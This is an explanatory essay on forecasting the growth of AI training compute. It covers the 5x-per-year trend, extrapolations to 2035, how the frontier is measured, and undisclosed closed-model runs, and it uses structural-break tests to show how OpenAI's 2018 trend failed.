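# How long can AI training compute keep growing? Forecasting a trend that may be breaking

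## Training compute and what ten more years of growth would mean

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. For the largest models, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling roughly every five months. By comparison, Moore's law described the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years. Much of the recent progress in AI accompanied this growth in compute, so forecasters want to know how long it can last, how likely it is to slow, and how to tell whether it has already started slowing.

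### What a training run is

Today's AI models are neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple processing nodes. The strength of each connection between nodes is a number called a weight, and a training run sets these weights. The developer's computers feed the network an example, such as a passage of text, compare its output with the right answer, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. The first stage, pre-training, goes through billions or trillions of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, says this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

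Nearly all of this work consists of adding and multiplying numbers with fractional parts. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. People often confuse this total with a computer's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. A faster computer finishes the same run sooner, but the training compute doesn't change. OpenAI's GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of that size in a month. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps the largest public database of AI models, estimates GPT-4's training compute at about 2×10^25 FLOP.

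Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took 3×10^23 FLOP, and that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5×10^26. As of September 2026, Grok 4 was the largest training run Epoch knew of. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, published by Transformer, calculates that 10^27 FLOP, about twice Grok 4's total, would be enough to repeat the training of GPT-2 (2019) a million times.

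Training compute is worth tracking partly for practical reasons. Models from 2010 and 2026 can be compared in the same unit, and compute requires chips, money and electricity, which outsiders can count. Compute also correlates with performance. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that about two thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade came from larger scale, and it judged compute to be the best available predictor of broad capabilities. Epoch AI also notes that some regulatory frameworks apply a threshold of 10^23 FLOP.

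That case is weaker than it was in 2024. In late 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare models by pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and he published OpenAI's own values. From these, the newsletter writer thezvi concluded in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pre-training differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. On that reading, OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training, the refinement that follows pre-training, and from the shift to models that reason at length before they answer. Efficiency gains also let developers reach the same result with fewer FLOP. Forecasting how much capability training compute will produce is therefore a separate and harder problem than forecasting the compute itself.

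### One rate in three units

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models grows 5× a year. It also expresses this rate as a doubling every 5.2 months and as 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, and readers of forecasts in this area need to be able to convert between the three. The rate comes from a trend line through the "frontier" models, defined as the top five by training compute.

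An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the orders of magnitude gained in a year are the base-10 logarithm of the growth factor:

orders of magnitude per year = log(growth factor) = log 5 ≈ 0.70

The doubling time follows from asking how many months of such growth make a factor of two:

doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 ÷ log(growth factor) = 12 × 0.301 ÷ 0.699 ≈ 5.2

In the other direction, 10^0.7 gives back 5, and so does 2^(12/5.2), apart from rounding.

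Orders of magnitude are the easiest of the three to use over long horizons because they can be added. Grok 4's training compute was 5×10^26 FLOP, or 10^26.7. Growth of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year adds 7 over ten years, which gives 10^33.7, or 5×10^33 FLOP.

A small error in the growth rate becomes a large error in the forecast over ten years. Epoch estimates that training compute grows 5× per year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6×. Growth at 6× would give 1.5 times as much compute as growth at 4× after one year, and about 58 times as much (1.5^10) after ten.

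### The largest run in 2035

The quantity to forecast is the size of the largest training run in 2035, and the starting point is Grok 4 in 2025. The table applies four constant growth factors to Grok 4's training compute for ten years.

| Growth factor per year | Doubling time | Growth over ten years | Largest run in 2035 (FLOP) | Time it would need on all AI chips in service at the end of 2025 |
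|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 5.2 months | 9.8 million-fold | 5×10^33 | 16,000 years |
| 4× | 6 months | 1.0 million-fold | 5×10^32 | 1,700 years |
| 2.5× | 9 months | 9,500-fold | 5×10^30 | 16 years |
| 1.4× | 25 months | 29-fold | 1.4×10^28 | 18 days |

The 5× row continues Epoch's central estimate, and 4× is the low end of its interval. Epoch's dashboard shows the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter growing by about 2.5× a year, so in the 2.5× row the largest run grows only as fast as chip sales. The 1.4× row matches Epoch's finding that the speed of the hardware behind the largest models has grown by about that much a year since 2018. A developer's training compute would grow at this rate if it upgraded its chips but kept their number and the training time the same.

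The last column roughly estimates how long the world's deployed AI chips would take to complete each run. Epoch AI put their capacity at about 12 million H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it) at the end of 2025, assuming that deployment lags by two quarters. An H100 can perform 1,979 teraFLOP per second (a teraFLOP is 10^12 FLOP) in 8-bit arithmetic, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and the column assumes that a run achieves 40% of that. At this pace, the world's stock would have finished training Grok 4 in about 15 hours. The column does not test whether a run is feasible, since the stock of chips grows every quarter, but it does show that practically all the hardware for a run of 5×10^33 FLOP has yet to be made.

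The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than 300,000, which dwarfs the uncertainty about the starting point. Epoch warns that its figures for Grok 4 rest largely on public statements from xAI, which are often vague. If those figures are wrong by a factor of three, every row shifts by a factor of three, equivalent to about eight months of growth at 5× a year. An error in the growth rate matters more because it compounds over the ten years.

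### Two ways to take the number apart

Most of the later work in a forecast uses one of two identities, equations that hold by definition. The one that suits questions about money is

training compute = spending × FLOP per dollar.

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million. It reached the same median in two ways, from the rental price of the chips and from their depreciation plus electricity. Dividing 5×10^26 FLOP by $490 million gives about 10^18 FLOP per dollar.

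Epoch AI's dashboard shows training costs rising by 3.5× a year and the inflation-adjusted performance per dollar of AI chips rising by 1.49× a year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2×, close to the 5× annual growth in training compute that Epoch measures directly. The match deserves limited weight because the price-performance figure starts only in 2023 and covers spending on AI chips for all uses, not only training. Still, about three quarters of the growth, measured in orders of magnitude, comes from higher spending. Epoch also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending, with a smaller contribution from better hardware.

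For questions about hardware and time the useful identity is

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × utilization × duration.

Speed here means the chip's peak speed, as its maker specifies it. Utilization is the share of that peak that the run achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the institute's methods, gives 30 to 50% as typical for large runs. The guide also works through the example of ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020 on about 2,500 chip-days of Nvidia's V100. At 125 teraFLOP per second and 30% utilization, that comes to 8.1×10^21 FLOP.

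Outsiders can use the same identity in reverse to check an estimate. Epoch estimates that Grok 4's training used 246 million H100-hours, or a little over 100 days on 100,000 chips. At 5×10^26 FLOP in total, each chip averaged about 565 teraFLOP per second. This is 29% of the H100's 8-bit peak, just under the typical range. The chip's 16-bit peak is half as high, so the implied utilization in 16-bit arithmetic would be 57%, which is suspiciously high. Neither result is a serious concern. But the operation count and the chip-hours both derive from xAI's statements about its training resources, so their agreement is better evidence that the arithmetic is right than that xAI's statements are accurate.

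The two identities help with forecasting because their factors have different limits. Budgets limit spending, factories limit the number of chips, and developers will wait only so long for a run to finish. Neither identity is enough to make a forecast by itself.

### Can grow, will grow, would grow

Discussions of compute growth often confuse whether it can continue, whether it will, and what a straight extrapolation gives. The table above contains only extrapolations. These are projections of how large the largest run would become if it grew by a given factor every year, and they can be correct even if 2035 turns out quite differently. A prediction would give the likelihood of an outcome without assuming a growth rate.

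*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026), a preprint about how much computation a given energy supply could support, extrapolates the compute of the largest training run from 2026 to 2035 at three growth rates. It gets 10^31.4 FLOP at 3.5× a year, 10^32.1 at 4.2× and 10^35.5 at 10×, and calls these "conditional extrapolations rather than predictions". All three start from 3×10^26 FLOP in 2026, which is less than Epoch's figure for Grok 4 a year earlier. Growth of 4.2× a year from Grok 4 would instead lead to 10^32.9 FLOP in 2035, about seven times Sharma's result for the same rate.

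Extrapolating training compute has worked reasonably well over short periods. Epoch's 2024 analysis extrapolated from GPT-3 to estimate the compute of the largest model by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Growth of 4× a year gives 1×10^25 FLOP and 5× gives 3×10^25, on either side of the 2×10^25 that Epoch estimates for GPT-4. However, Epoch had fitted those growth rates to data that included GPT-4, so the match was not a real forecast. Trends fitted only to data from before GPT-3 would have ranged from 3.2× to 6.9× a year, giving estimates from about 8×10^24 to 7×10^25 FLOP. That range still contains GPT-4, but its ends are almost a factor of nine apart after less than three years of extrapolation.

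Two years later a similar extrapolation failed. According to Transformer, each GPT model had been roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and on that pattern GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training. Although it had not hit a physical limit, OpenAI broke the pattern with GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, after the disappointing reception of the very large GPT-4.5.

Whether growth can continue depends on physics, engineering and supply. Sharma, for example, treats training compute as energy used multiplied by operations per unit of energy. Even if energy use grows 100-fold to 1,000-fold over nine years, which is a generous assumption, the 3.5× scenario still needs hardware that is roughly 100 times more efficient. Sharma regards this as feasible and the 10× scenario as close to the thermodynamic limit. The preprint is inconsistent about the 3.5× scenario, since one of its figures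 gives it only a tenfold gain in efficiency. Even a sound argument of this kind only sets a ceiling, and a company may have good reasons to stay far below it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

Whether growth will continue depends on what companies, investors and governments decide, so the answer has to be a probability. Epoch's dashboard describes present trends as apparently set to continue through 2030, but this covers only half of the ten years and comes without odds. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks forecasters the more specific question of whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before 1 June 2027. That is twice the compute used to train Grok 4. If training compute grew 5× a year from Grok 4, it would have reached this threshold around the end of 2025, and at 2.5× a year it would have done so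 in the spring of 2026. At 1.4× a year, it would reach the threshold in about August 2027, after the deadline.

Such a question can be scored only if outsiders can learn how large the runs are. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public evidence on 27 closed systems, whose developers do not release the weights, and found no estimate of training compute for 19 of them, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. By September 2026, when Grok 4 still topped Epoch's list, 5× growth from its release would have implied a run of about 3×10^27 FLOP. The list alone can't show whether growth has slowed or some developer has trained a model of that size and published too little for anyone to estimate its compute.

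## Choosing what to measure

Epoch AI's figure of 5× a year covers only language models in the top five by training compute since 2020. It excludes compute used before the final training run. An analyst who changes any of these conditions gets a different growth rate from much the same database, regardless of any assumptions about chips or money.

### Which models count

The widest selection includes every notable model. Epoch AI calls a model notable if its paper has more than 1,000 citations, it set a new best result on a recognized benchmark, it is historically important, or it runs in a widely used product. Many of these are academic models trained with little compute, so their trend describes the field as a whole. A narrower selection keeps only models that ranked in the top five or ten by training compute at release. The narrowest is the running record, which rises only when a training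 run uses more compute than any before it. *Frontier training compute* (Poleg) charts this record from Epoch's database.

The table takes growth rates from Epoch's 2024 update and applies each to Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP for ten years.

| Models counted | Years | Growth factor per year | Largest run in 2035 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 7×10^32 |
| Top ten at release | 2010–2024 | 5.3× | 9×10^33 |
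| Top ten, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018–2024 | 4.2× | 9×10^32 |
| Top ten, with the AlphaGo systems | 2018–2024 | 3.3× | 8×10^31 |
| Notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5× | 3×10^36 |
| Top ten language models | 2020–2024 | 5.0× | 5×10^33 |

The 9.5× row is a poor guide to the future because it reflects a one-time catch-up. Language models began with far less training compute than the largest AI systems, and their compute grew very fast until they caught up around 2020. Without that row, the forecasts still differ by a factor of about 100.

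The two AlphaGo rows differ only in whether they include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, programs that Google DeepMind trained to play the board game Go. These programs used far more compute than anything else at the time, mostly to simulate games for training data. Including them makes later growth look slower because they came near the start of the period. Epoch reasonably prefers to exclude them as atypical, but this choice changes the 2035 forecast by a factor of 11.

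The number of models counted as the frontier matters much less. Epoch tried every cut-off from the top five to the top twenty and estimated that training compute grew by between 5.2× and 5.4× a year from 2010 to 2024.

The forecast is about the largest run in 2035, but Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, caution against fitting a trend to the running record because outliers dominate it. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. One analyst who looked only at the record in those years concluded that growth had stalled.

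The record's growth rate also depends heavily on its last point. The record grew about 4.3× a year from GPT-3 in May 2020 to Grok 4 in July 2025. If Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 is three times too high, the rate was 3.5×, and if it is three times too low, 5.3×. A trend through the top five or ten models gives a steadier rate, but the record is still the right starting point for the extrapolation.

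### Which years, and three eras of growth

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone models published between 1952 and 2022 and fitted straight lines to the logarithm of their training compute. They divided that period into three eras.

| Era and models | Models in the fit | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months (17.0–29.3) | 1.5× |
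| Deep learning, 2010–2022, regular-scale models | 72 | 5.7 months (4.3–9.0) | 4.3× |
| Large-scale models, late 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months (7.7–17.1) | 2.3× |

In the first era, compute grew at about the pace of Moore's law. Growth sped up around 2010 with deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. The third era, which overlaps with the second, began in late 2015 with AlphaGo, when large companies started to train models with compute far above the existing trend. Compute for these models then grew more slowly than compute for the models below them.

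The third trend is the least well supported. Sevilla and colleagues picked out the large-scale models by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced their selection. Other thresholds gave similar doubling times, up to 11.6 months, but they acknowledged that the slower growth might be noise. The trend would also have forecast poorly. Extended from its early 2022 level of about 8×10^23 FLOP, it reaches 1.4×10^25 FLOP by July 2025, but Grok 4 used roughly 35 times that.

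OpenAI's 2018 analysis, based on 15 systems, found a doubling time of 3.4 months, far shorter than the 5.7 months Sevilla and colleagues found for the deep-learning era. To explain the difference, they limited their own data to roughly OpenAI's period, from the image-recognition model AlexNet in 2012 to the game-playing system AlphaZero in 2017. All 31 of their models from those years together gave a doubling time of 3.7 months. A trend line that starts with small academic models and ends with DeepMind's game-playing systems will be steep. When they removed the seven large-scale models, the doubling time rose to 4.5 months, and when they extended the full set to 2022, it rose to 5.7. The 95% interval around the 3.7-month estimate runs from 2.8 to 6.2 months, so the short series was also consistent with the slower rate.

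The 5.7-month figure comes from models of all kinds with the largest ones removed, while Epoch's present figure of 5.2 months comes from the largest language models alone, so the second does not confirm the first. The measured growth rate also depends on how the frontier is defined. When Epoch AI applied the 2022 definition of large-scale models to data running to May 2024, it got 3.7× a year since 2010, compared with 5.3× for the top ten. Over ten years, growth at those two rates differs by a factor of 36.

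### What counts as training

Epoch's database records the compute of the final run, including the pre-training of any base model the developer built on, but leaves out trial runs and abandoned versions. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* recommends excluding these partly because developers seldom report them. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. If that share changes, compute for final runs and total R&D compute can grow at different rates for years.

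Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers now use it after pre-training to produce models that reason at length. Epoch AI records fine-tuning in a separate column from training compute, and defines it as further training of a finished model in a distinct phase. Reinforcement learning on a pre-trained model could go in either column.

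For years this hardly mattered, because most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. That changed with the reasoning models of late 2024. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) cites an estimate that developers could scale up post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would go from using 1% as much compute as pre-training to using the same amount in eight months, and a series that left it out would then miss half of the run's compute.

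Synthetic data raises a similar problem. A developer can use a large model to write training material for a smaller one, and Epoch asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that went into the larger one. The AlphaGo estimates include the compute used for simulated games. There is no settled convention for language models, so a forecast for 2035 has to state which convention it uses.

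### Two ways to estimate a model's compute

When a developer doesn't publish the total, outsiders can count the operations. To process one token, a word or piece of a word, a network multiplies a number by each weight and adds up the results, which takes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many again. That makes six operations per weight and token:

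training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens × passes through the data

Parameters are the numbers that training sets, nearly all of them weights. Epoch's worked example is the original transformer, the 2017 network whose design underlies today's language models. Google's researchers trained it for 300,000 steps on 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens. Adding up the layers one by one gives 3.1×10^8 operations to process a token, and tripling this to cover the adjustment gives

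3 × 3.1×10^8 × 7.5×10^9 ≈ 7.0×10^18 FLOP.

The shortcut with all 213 million parameters gives 9.6×10^18, which is almost 40% too high. About 62 million of those parameters are in lookup tables, which require no arithmetic. Without them, the shortcut gives 6.8×10^18. Mixture-of-experts models need a larger correction because they use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count.

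The second method multiplies chips by time, peak speed and utilization. GPT-4 is a good example because OpenAI has published neither its size nor its training data. Leaked data that the research firm SemiAnalysis analyzed suggests, according to Transformer, that OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a 16-bit peak of 312 teraFLOP per second. With 95 days and 30% utilization, the estimate is

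25,000 × 95 × 86,400 × 3.12×10^14 × 0.3 ≈ 1.9×10^25 FLOP,

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. This agrees with Epoch's figure of 2×10^25. With 100 days and 50% utilization, the result would be 3.4×10^25.

Utilization is the weak point of this method. Epoch AI's guide lists reported rates from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. Reinforcement learning widens the range, since chips that generate attempts at tasks spend more time idle. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% for pre-training and 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning in the main text of their analysis, but their appendix gives 1 to 10% for reinforcement learning. An outsider who knows only how many chips were used and how many weeks they ran can therefore overestimate or underestimate compute several times over if much of the run was reinforcement learning.

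For models where Epoch AI could apply both methods, the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7, which is the error to expect when the developer has published the details. Epoch grades its database entries by confidence, with each grade meant as a 90% interval: within a factor of 3 for "confident" entries, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. It grades GPT-4 as speculative because the inputs are secondhand. A factor of 31 around 2×10^25 FLOP gives a range from 6×10^23 to 6×10^26 FLOP, and the top of that range is above Epoch's figure for Grok 4. GPT-4's compute may be better known than this, because the grade applies to the least certain of a model's compute, parameters and data. If compute grows 5× a year, an error of 31× equals a little over two years of growth.

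Errors of this size affect an estimated growth rate less than they affect a single entry, as long as they are random and spread over many models. They distort the growth rate most when the estimates for the newest models are all too high or all too low.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August but published no training compute for either. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, puts GPT-4.5's pre-training compute at ten times GPT-4's, which would be about 2×10^26 FLOP. That fits a page of notes on the model, *GPT 4.5*, which reports OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company was aiming for another tenfold jump and had to train across several clusters because no single one was big enough.

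Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. It argues that new reasoning methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch's illustration, a model that needs $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be replaced by one that needs $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. Epoch stresses that the tenfold saving is a rough figure based on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

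This explains how OpenAI could get a better model from a smaller run, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 and get a better model still. Epoch argues that reinforcement learning at that scale would have required more experiments and more high-quality training tasks than OpenAI had time for. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been waiting for a model called GPT-5 since 2023. The explanation is plausible, but it relies on inferences about OpenAI's motives rather than published measurements of the two runs.

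Whether OpenAI's training compute fell in 2025 therefore depends on which measure is used. The training compute of its flagship models probably fell, but Epoch thinks the total for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. The change didn't affect the running record, since xAI had just set a new one with Grok 4.

The largest models were often not the best ones, so a data series tracking the training compute of the best-performing models would have shown a slowdown well before GPT-5. Epoch notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's compute. That is growth of under 1.6× a year, compared with about 5× for the largest runs.

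In September 2025 Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would reverse the drop, needing much more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that post-training could not keep growing so fast for much more than a year, and that OpenAI would soon have many more chips. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that he expected no pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027. Together the two predictions imply a fairly narrow range for GPT-6, from somewhere above 2×10^26 up to 10^27 FLOP if pre-training made up most of the run.

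OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but no estimate of its training compute appears to be public. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which run to 18 November 2026, rank it first on Epoch's capability index, with a score of 166, but give no compute figure. The closed 2026 releases in Costa's audit also lack compute estimates. Epoch may well have been right about GPT-6, but nobody outside OpenAI can check.

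### When the largest runs go unpublished

Missing compute figures can distort the trend because developers don't withhold them at random. The companies that can afford the largest runs mostly sell access to closed models, which gives them commercial reasons to withhold the figures. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues listed undisclosed models as one possible cause of the slow growth they found among large-scale models.

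With Grok 4 still holding the record for known training compute in September 2026, the record's average growth rate since GPT-3 falls from 4.3× a year to about 3.2×, whether or not anyone has trained a larger model. Tracking the top five models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the five are chosen only from models whose compute someone could estimate. Epoch's rate of 5× a year, from a dashboard updated in November 2026, is therefore probably a good description of 2020 to 2025 but weak evidence about 2026. When the known record stops rising, forecasters should widen their range for current growth in both directions.

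The same gap affects projections of how many large models there will be. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. The first was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. The projection covers only models with a compute estimate, so a low count in 2027 could mean that growth slowed or that developers stopped publishing.

One way to estimate undisclosed training compute is to infer it from a model's performance. Epoch AI fits a curve of benchmark scores against training compute for models where both are known, then uses the curve to estimate an undisclosed model's compute from its scores. This assumes that the model turns compute into performance about as efficiently as the others do. If it doesn't, the estimate can be wrong. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, so a curve fitted to older models would tend to show that it used more training compute, but Epoch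 believes it used less. These estimates also can't be used to study how compute affects capability, because they already assume a relationship between the two.

A better substitute is to measure how much compute each developer has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, growth of about 4× a year. OpenAI has disclosed its total power capacity over time, so this estimate has a firmer basis than any guess about a single closed model. About half of the compute went to research and development in 2025. If OpenAI devoted half of its year-end capacity to one 100-day run, at 30% of the chips' peak 8-bit performance, the run would reach about 4.5×10^27 FLOP, nine times Grok 4's total. A company is unlikely to give up all its other experiments for three months, so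 this is closer to a ceiling than an estimate. But it means the lack of a known run above 5×10^26 FLOP is not evidence of a chip shortage.

Developers could fill this gap by reporting their training compute, as Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* asks them to. The request seems to have had little effect on the companies that matter most for this series, since they have not disclosed the compute used to train their newest models.

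### Counting parameters instead

Some analysts measure model size instead of training compute, and by that measure growth has slowed sharply. A spring 2026 report by the market research firm Omdia, covered by the Cyprus Mail, found that the parameter counts of frontier models had grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021.

Parameters and compute used to rise together. An earlier study by Sevilla and others found that the parameter counts of language models doubled every four to eight months after a jump between 2016 and 2018, which is close to the pace of compute growth. But parameters are only one factor in compute. A developer can increase compute without enlarging the model by training it on more text or adding reinforcement learning. Developers have a good commercial reason to do this, since a smaller model costs less each time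 a customer uses it. Mixture-of-experts designs weaken the link further, because a model can gain parameters without using more of them for each token.

More text alone can't easily explain the whole gap between 5% annual growth in parameters and 5× annual growth in compute. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and used 3×10^23 FLOP. Dividing the compute by six times the parameter count gives about 290 billion training tokens. Five years of growth at those two rates would raise this about 2,400-fold, to some 700 trillion tokens. Part of the gap probably comes, again, from the choice of models. If Omdia defines the frontier as the most capable models and Epoch defines it as the largest runs, the relevant growth in compute since GPT-4 is under 1.6× a year, and moderately more training on models of similar size could account for that.

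Omdia's analyst Alexander Harrowell attributes much of the slowdown to AI agents, which get part of their performance from using other software and so need less from the model itself. He also notes that earlier slowdowns came during "AI winters", when the whole field struggled, which is clearly not the case now. His account may explain why models stopped getting bigger, but we can infer little from it about the size of training runs. If training compute had grown at Omdia's 5% rate and continued to do so, the largest run in 2035 would be about 8×10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's research chips at the end of 2025 could have finished that in under three weeks.

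## Testing whether the trend has already changed

A growth rate fitted to several years of data is an average over those years. If growth slowed partway through, the fitted rate is too high for the recent years, and a forecast that extends it will overestimate future growth if the slowdown lasts. A lasting change in the growth rate is called a trend break. Trend breaks are hard to distinguish from ordinary scatter, because individual models fall above and below the trend line even when the growth rate is constant.

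### Telling a break from noise

On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth is a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a break at a known date in 1960. The analyst fits one line to the whole series, then fits two separate lines, one to the points before the date and one to the points after it. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test asks whether they fit better than luck would explain. It measures misfit by the residual sum of squares (RSS), which is the vertical distance from each point to its line, squared and added up. For a series of n points,

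F = [(RSS of one line − RSS of two lines) ÷ 2] ÷ [RSS of two lines ÷ (n − 4)]

The 2 is the number of extra parameters in the two-line version, and the 4 is its total. If F exceeds a threshold from standard tables, an unchanged trend would produce a gap this large less than 5% of the time.

The date has to come from outside the data, such as the date of a new law or a new chip. An analyst who picks the date by looking at the chart has in effect tried many dates and kept the most striking. In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published a method for finding the date from the data, which also allows several breaks. It tries every way of cutting the series into a given number of segments, keeps the cut with the lowest total RSS, and tests whether one more break would improve the fit enough to justify it. The threshold has to be higher than for a date fixed in advance, because the best of many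 dates can look significant by chance. For a single break in a straight line, commonly used tables raise it from about 3.0 to about 5.9 in large samples. Those tables don't strictly cover a regression on time, so careful analysts simulate the threshold. The method also needs a minimum number of points in each segment, often 15% of the series, so it can't find a break in the most recent stretch.

An example shows how much this matters. Suppose the compute used in the largest training run grows 5× a year for eight years and 2.5× a year after that, and each year's run uses either twice or half as much as the true trend predicts. The table gives the base-10 logarithm of each run's FLOP.

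| Year | Largest run | Year | Largest run | If 5× growth had continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3 | 9 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| 2 | 20.4 | 10 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| 3 | 21.1 | 11 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| 4 | 22.4 | 12 | 26.8 | 27.7 |
| 5 | 23.1 | 13 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| 6 | 23.2 | 14 | 27.0 | 29.1 |
| 7 | 23.9 | 15 | 27.4 | 29.8 |
| 8 | 25.2 | 16 | 28.4 | 30.5 |

A forecaster in year 12, four years after growth halved, gets an RSS of 1.76 from fitting one line and 1.08 from fitting two. That makes F = (0.68 ÷ 2) ÷ (1.08 ÷ 8) = 2.5, well under the threshold of 4.5 for a series this short, so the Chow test misses the break even when the forecaster knows its exact date. By then, projections from the old trend are 16 times too high, and a single line through all twelve points puts growth at 4.0× a year when the true rate is 2.5×. In year 16, F reaches 8.0 against a threshold of 3.9, and the test clearly detects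 the break.

Only the points after a break in the trend carry information about the new slope. With the same scatter, a slope fitted to four yearly points is about three times as uncertain as one fitted to eight. The slope is even less certain with real compute data, because errors in the newest estimates can all be in the same direction.

### OpenAI's trend of 2018

In May 2018 OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, an analysis of the training compute of well-known AI systems since 2012. Its unit was the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64×10^19 FLOP. Training AlexNet in 2012 took about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, and AlphaGo Zero in 2017 took 300,000 times as much. Training compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew 11.5× a year.

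OpenAI wrote that, with enough economic incentive, the trend could continue for "several more years". It had three reasons to think so. First, startups were designing chips specifically for AI, and some claimed their chips would deliver much more computing per watt within a year or two. Second, researchers had found new ways to spread one training run over many chips, and could in principle combine these methods. Third, cost did not look like an obstacle, because the hardware behind the largest runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware.

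The post was more careful than its reputation. OpenAI wrote that cost would eventually limit the number of chips in a run and that physics would limit the chips' efficiency. Ryan Carey soon tried to estimate when the cost limit would arrive. OpenAI also wrote that past trends were not enough to predict how long this one would last. Its firmest statement was that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would *not* continue in the short term. OpenAI was claiming only that the trend could continue, and gave no probability, so readers who extended the trend for years were making a different claim.

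The post itself included evidence that the trend might not last. OpenAI reported that most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics chips, and that large results from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. Much of the growth came from using more chips. Going from a few chips to a hundred takes a modest budget and some clever engineering, but each further increase by the same factor costs far more than the last.

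The trend failed almost at once, and by so much that no formal test is needed to reject it. At 3.4 months per doubling, the largest run in May 2020 should have used about 9×10^25 FLOP. GPT-3, the largest that year, used 3×10^23, about 300 times less. An analyst who added newer runs to OpenAI's chart in early 2021 found less than one doubling since 2018, compared with about ten in the three years before.

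The error kept compounding. AlphaGo Zero used about 1,860 petaflop/s-days in October 2017, and Grok 4 came out 93 months later:

1,860 × 8.64×10^19 ≈ 1.6×10^23 FLOP

93 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 27.4 doublings

1.6×10^23 × 2^27.4 ≈ 3×10^31 FLOP

That is more than 50,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. All the AI chips in service at the end of 2025 would have needed about 90 years to finish such a run.

Part of this error comes from starting at AlphaGo Zero, which was far above the general trend. Growth of 4.2× a year, Epoch AI's estimate for the frontier after 2018, would have given 1.1×10^28 FLOP from that starting point, still about 20 times too high. The growth rate accounts for the remaining factor of roughly 2,500. The miss is also outside the statistical uncertainty of the original fit, which covers only scatter around a trend that stays the same. Even the slow end of the interval that Sevilla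 and colleagues found for those years, a doubling every 6.2 months, leads to ten times Grok 4's compute.

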